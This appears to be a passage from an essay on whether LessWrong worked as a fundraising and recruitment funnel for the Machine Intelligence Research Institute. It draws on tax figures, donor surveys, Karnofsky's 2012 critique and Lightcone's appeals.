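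Funding from that source then stopped. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes Lightcone's explanation that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, would no longer accept recommendations to fund it. Pollock attributes this to the foundation's worries about its reputation. Lightcone said it had lost two of its three biggest funders, leaving the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from Tallinn. In its appeal for 2025, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone asked the wider community for about $3 million.

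In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure again asked for donations, seeking at least $2 million. That year LessWrong and Lightcone's smaller projects had used about $1.7 million of donations, and Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference site in Berkeley, had used about $400,000, not counting $1 million in mortgage interest deferred from 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would add 12.5 per cent to gifts of up to $2.6 million. If the total came to less than $1.4 million, the team expected to shut down and sell Lighthaven. By June 2026 the donation page for Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155.

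Lightcone's fundraising appeals would have been familiar to a reader from 2010. It called itself "the best bet you have for converting money into good futures", and its head wrote that the best way he knew to improve the world was to help more people realise how much AI would matter. But the money from these appeals goes to Lightcone itself, which runs the forum.

Its remaining ties to MIRI are looser. Lightcone worked on the website and marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and claimed about 7 per cent of the credit for the book's impact. MIRI's return for 2024 lists Salamon and Evans, the donor from the 2010 challenge, as unpaid board members.

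## Whether it brought in money and people

By April 2014 MIRI had asked nearly everyone who gave it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. About 35 people answered, and 21 of them named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). So the posts brought in donors, whatever Yudkowsky intended. Their share of MIRI's income is harder to estimate, because a few rich people supplied most of it, and the most important of them arrived before Overcoming Bias existed.

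### The accounts before and after 2009

The institute had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to Reinhart's figures in *SIAI*. Donations began to climb in 2006, which he attributed to new large donors. In 2007, three of them (Brian Cartmell, Robert Zahra and the investor Peter Thiel) gave a total of $323,000, most of the money donated to the institute that year.

The tax return for 2009, the year LessWrong opened, put gifts at $432,139. Total receipts were $631,794, as one of the institute's officers told GiveWell. The later returns, which ProPublica has collected, show the following, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

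| Year | Total revenue | Gifts | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $756,000 | $159,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $664,000 | $282,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 |
| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $1,238,000 | $7,000 |
| 2015 | $1,659,000 | $1,584,000 | $22,000 |
| 2016 | $2,359,000 | $2,278,000 | $13,000 |

(Gifts exceed revenue in 2014 because the charity lost money on assets it sold.)

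Gifts rose by 75 per cent between 2009 and 2010, which fits Yudkowsky's remark to Baez that the institute was growing faster. They then fell by 12 per cent in 2011, a year with two matched appeals. Nearly half of the increase in total revenue between 2011 and 2012 came from selling assets.

Even the rise in gifts may have had little to do with the forum. In February 2011 the institute's representatives told GiveWell that it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total. The Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, also brought in money. It charged for entry from 2008 and made a surplus in 2010, and Reinhart thought its publicity would also lead to donations later. But MIRI reported that some supporters had bought tickets instead of donating, so the conference may also have reduced gifts.

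Matched appeals also make it harder to tell how much money LessWrong brought in. If donors fully meet a $125,000 match, half of the resulting $250,000 comes from the people who offered the match, and some of the rest may be money that others would have given later in the year anyway.

Reinhart had expected the institute to be funded by small gifts from futurists and "small scale rationalists", and wrote that he must have been out of touch. In an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), he said that the institute couldn't have provided its services without Thiel's early support. He proposed that LessWrong members form task forces to find other money by applying for grants, selling software or entering prize competitions. He gave this advice two years after LessWrong opened, which suggests that the forum wasn't yet supplying a broad base of donors.

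### How the largest donors arrived

Thiel did not come through LessWrong or the Sequences. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, he offered in December 2005 to match up to $100,000 in gifts and joined the institute's board of advisers the following February. Overcoming Bias began nine months later. A LessWrong member who discussed Reinhart's draft thought the institute would never have won Thiel over if it had not moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), suspected that Thiel gave because he liked the conference or ambitious technology in general, rather than because he cared much about Friendly AI.

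Edwin Evans, who co-sponsored the 2010 challenge, didn't come through the rationality essays either. Muehlhauser, in a 2013 comment under *The Singularity Wars*, named him among the useful people who had arrived through the institute's writings about AI. Evans remained a donor, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* lists him among those who gave roughly $5,000 or more.

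It is harder to tell whether LessWrong brought in Jaan Tallinn. GiveWell's notes don't record where he first found the institute's ideas. Timelines quotes a statement that he cites MIRI as a key source for his views on AI risk, which could mean the essays, the conference or the technical papers. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) named him as MIRI's third-largest donor and Thiel as its largest.

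Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI $763,970 in 2017, about 30 per cent of that winter's fundraiser total. In May 2021 MIRI announced another $4.4 million from him, along with $15.6 million in a different cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor. Timelines gives the amounts but not how Buterin learned of MIRI. His gifts show that the later totals depend little on the number of readers. Donations rose from $7.6 million in 2020 to $25.8 million in 2021, then fell to $1.6 million in 2022. MIRI has said that it tends to receive a lot from cryptocurrency holders in boom years.

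MIRI raised about $1.66 million in its 2013 fundraising year, which ran from March to the following February, according to its own breakdown. Jed McCaleb, who created the payment system Ripple, gave $525,000 in its currency, Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn gave $100,000. Other individuals and the employers who matched their gifts gave $690,000. The 21 donors who came through Yudkowsky's posts were 60 per cent of those who answered MIRI's question. If donors who came through the posts also gave 60 per cent of the $690,000, the essays accounted for roughly $414,000, or a quarter of the year's total.

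That estimate could be quite wrong. MIRI counted donors rather than dollars, it didn't ask anyone who gave less than $3,000, and a person's first contact isn't always what persuaded them. The estimate also assumes that none of the three largest donors came through the essays. If McCaleb did, the share rises to more than half. MIRI also grouped LessWrong with Overcoming Bias, so no one can separate the two in these answers.

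### What smaller donors said

Another four of the 35 first met MIRI through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. Yudkowsky published it in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. Timelines reports that the story was the first contact for "several larger donors", but it cites this same MIRI survey, so the donors it refers to are these four, who each gave more than $3,000 in a year. They could have read the story on a fan fiction site without visiting LessWrong. Including them, about 70 per cent of the respondents had come through something Yudkowsky wrote for a general audience.

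In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor says that discussions on LessWrong first convinced them that Friendly AI was more urgent than their earlier concerns. They then read MIRI's papers and checked some facts, but described this as "largely sanity-checking" because they were already persuaded. They worried that having learned about the subject from Yudkowsky would bias them towards his view, and spent four months thinking it over. A summer matching challenge finally prompted them to donate. MIRI chose to publish this story, so it may not be typical, but it describes almost exactly what critics mean by a funnel.

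Yudkowsky's essays also sometimes affected how people gave. In the discussion of *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), a reader announced a gift of $5,000, which counted for $20,000 because MIRI's backers were matching new large donors three to one. The reader announced it publicly because they had concluded from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" that donors should brag in public to encourage others. Reinhart had cited the same essay for the same purpose.

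By 2014 MIRI had found it very hard to get money from people who hadn't already spent a long time around the ideas of communities such as the rationalists. Its policy was therefore usually to "direct new contacts toward those circles" without trying hard to get donations from them straight away. This was explicitly a funnel, and MIRI called it a long-term fundraising strategy. But the leaders adopted it only after seeing where their donors had come from, and it covered several communities, not just LessWrong.

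The same review mentions donors who had supported MIRI because of its rationality work. When CFAR became independent, some of them moved their donations to CFAR, "as planned". A charity that taught rationality only to raise funds for AI research would have had no reason to plan that.

### Researchers and staff

In April 2003, long before he had a blog, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to get their attention. Timelines, which reports the message, presumes that the book became the Sequences. If so, the message is the earliest sign of a recruiting motive behind them.

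The institute described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" on its page of accomplishments for 2009, and added that many participants in its Visiting Fellows programme had first discovered the institute through the forum. It wrote this within a year or so of the forum's launch, when it could still easily remember how each fellow had arrived. RationalWiki's editors used the phrase "key venue" for both recruitment and fundraising, but the institute applied it only to recruitment.

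The distinction between staff and donors is less clear for the fellows. Their programme cost about $15,000 a month, but the institute's representatives told GiveWell in 2011 that it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". They didn't say who had donated, or whether the fellows would have given anyway. Still, the programme looks like pure spending on people but apparently brought in a good deal of money, so it is weaker evidence against the donor funnel claim.

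In the 2013 thread, Muehlhauser said that even recruits who had come to the institute through the AI writings probably reasoned better for having read the Sequences. Karnofsky, however, had written in 2012 that posting on LessWrong didn't seem to engage the kind of people most likely to matter in building advanced AI.

MIRI later found more direct ways to hire. Nate Soares was working at Google when he attended a MIRI research workshop in December 2013. He joined the staff within months and became executive director in 2015. CFAR ran a summer programme for MIRI in 2015 that, according to Timelines, was fairly successful at recruiting staff. LessWrong may have introduced some of these people to MIRI's field, but by then MIRI no longer assessed them there.

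Others shared the institute's worries without joining it. According to a 2014 Slate Star Codex post, former employees and many more unofficial supporters worked across the technology industry, including in Google's AI department. That is a considerable effect for a small charity, but it doesn't appear in the institute's financial accounts, and some of these people may have learned about the institute without LessWrong.

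### Karnofsky's case against donating

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky posted his assessment of the institute on LessWrong. He left it off GiveWell's blog because he believed that everyone who would be interested would see it on the forum, which suggests that he considered LessWrong a good place to reach the institute's donors. He told them that withholding their money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it.

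Karnofsky's first objection concerned Friendly AI. Even if the institute wrote a set of goals that it believed to be safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent once someone switched on an AI with those goals. A small mistake would be fatal by the institute's own reasoning, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

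Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would carry out the action it had chosen. He argued that almost all existing software already worked as tools, and that programmers could build very intelligent ones and use them to study the safety problem. Finally, he considered the institute's picture of the future too specific, because it depended on a sudden leap in machine ability. He estimated a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

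Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and thieves had taken $118,803 from it in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He saw no good evidence that its supporters reasoned better than other people, as they seemed to believe. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he thought they didn't prove that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their author could play. He also asked why a charity devoted to AI spent so much time on the forum, and suggested that one reason might be that spreading rationality would eventually bring the institute more and better support. If so, he argued, it was even more important to test whether its views came from better reasoning, and he saw no such tests.

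Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely agreed. He said the complaints were either right, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In a longer reply that July, he reported that courts had ordered the two former employees responsible for the theft to repay the full amount. Karnofsky quoted an older essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a machine built only to answer questions needs goals, since it must decide how to think and what to learn. Karnofsky found this too vague to answer his point about tools. Yudkowsky also responded publicly to the post, saying it had "a warm place in my heart" as only the second attempt at informed criticism of the institute.

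The institute's leaders knew in advance about a post urging people not to give it money, and Yudkowsky had already shown he was willing to delete posts when he removed Roko's. They still let the appeal stay on their own site, where it became the most popular post. This is stronger evidence than the founders' statements that LessWrong was not built solely to attract donors, because the post could have cost the institute substantial donations.

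Gifts rose by about a third between 2012 and 2013. The anonymous donor in MIRI's account named Karnofsky's critique as one of the biggest reasons for trusting the institute. The donor had found the objections "transparently foolish" and then saw that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rejected them on similar grounds. Nobody could have counted on that beforehand, though a cynic could call the debate good advertising.

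### Readers who gave elsewhere

Most respondents to LessWrong's 2012 reader survey did not see AI as the chief danger. Nearly 1,200 people answered a question about which catastrophe was most likely to kill most of humanity. An engineered pandemic came first with 23 per cent, followed by environmental collapse, and 13.5 per cent chose unfriendly AI. One member noted that natural and engineered pandemics together made up almost a third of the answers, and wondered whether the forum was discussing the wrong risks.

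Respondents volunteered, and keen members are more likely than occasional readers to fill in a long questionnaire, so the true share among all readers could well be lower. Respondents who chose another danger could still support the institute, since someone can think a pandemic is more likely but AI research is more neglected.

Many readers applied the forum's advice about calculated giving to other charities. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out where their money or time does the most good, grew up alongside LessWrong. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* found that LessWrong was one of the three most common places where members had first heard of the movement. Their favourite cause was poverty, and MIRI came fourth among the recipients of their donations. But a critic in the discussion of the survey pointed out that LessWrong had advertised it on its main page,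 while Giving What We Can, another large source of members, hadn't emailed it to its own. The survey therefore probably exaggerated both the forum's importance and the movement's interest in AI. Respondents to the surveys covering 2015 and 2016 gave by far the most money to the Against Malaria Foundation.

Defenders of the funnel claim can reasonably reply that any funnel loses most of the people who enter it, and that a charity of this size needed very few. The 21 donors in MIRI's survey equal less than 2 per cent of the number of people who answered the 2012 reader survey. Readers who left for effective altruism were not necessarily lost to MIRI either, because money from that movement later went to MIRI.

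The largest sums came from Open Philanthropy, which had begun as a project of GiveWell. Timelines lists grants to MIRI of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, about $14 million in total. MIRI received nearly $26 million in gifts from all sources from 2016 through 2020, although some of the grant money was for later years.

LessWrong's readers helped bring the institute to the attention of Karnofsky, its future funder. He wrote in 2012 that people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and that he was responding to the interest of his own audience. In an email exchange that MIRI (2014) published, he recalled arguing with LessWrong members in about 2009 over whether to give to the institute or to the Against Malaria Foundation, and finding many of them unreasonable.

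They didn't persuade him to pay, though. Open Philanthropy made its first grant four years after his critique and still had "strong reservations about the technical research". It gave much more in 2017, after an outside expert in machine learning strongly praised one of MIRI's papers. By then it had also made more grants to others in the field, so funding MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.
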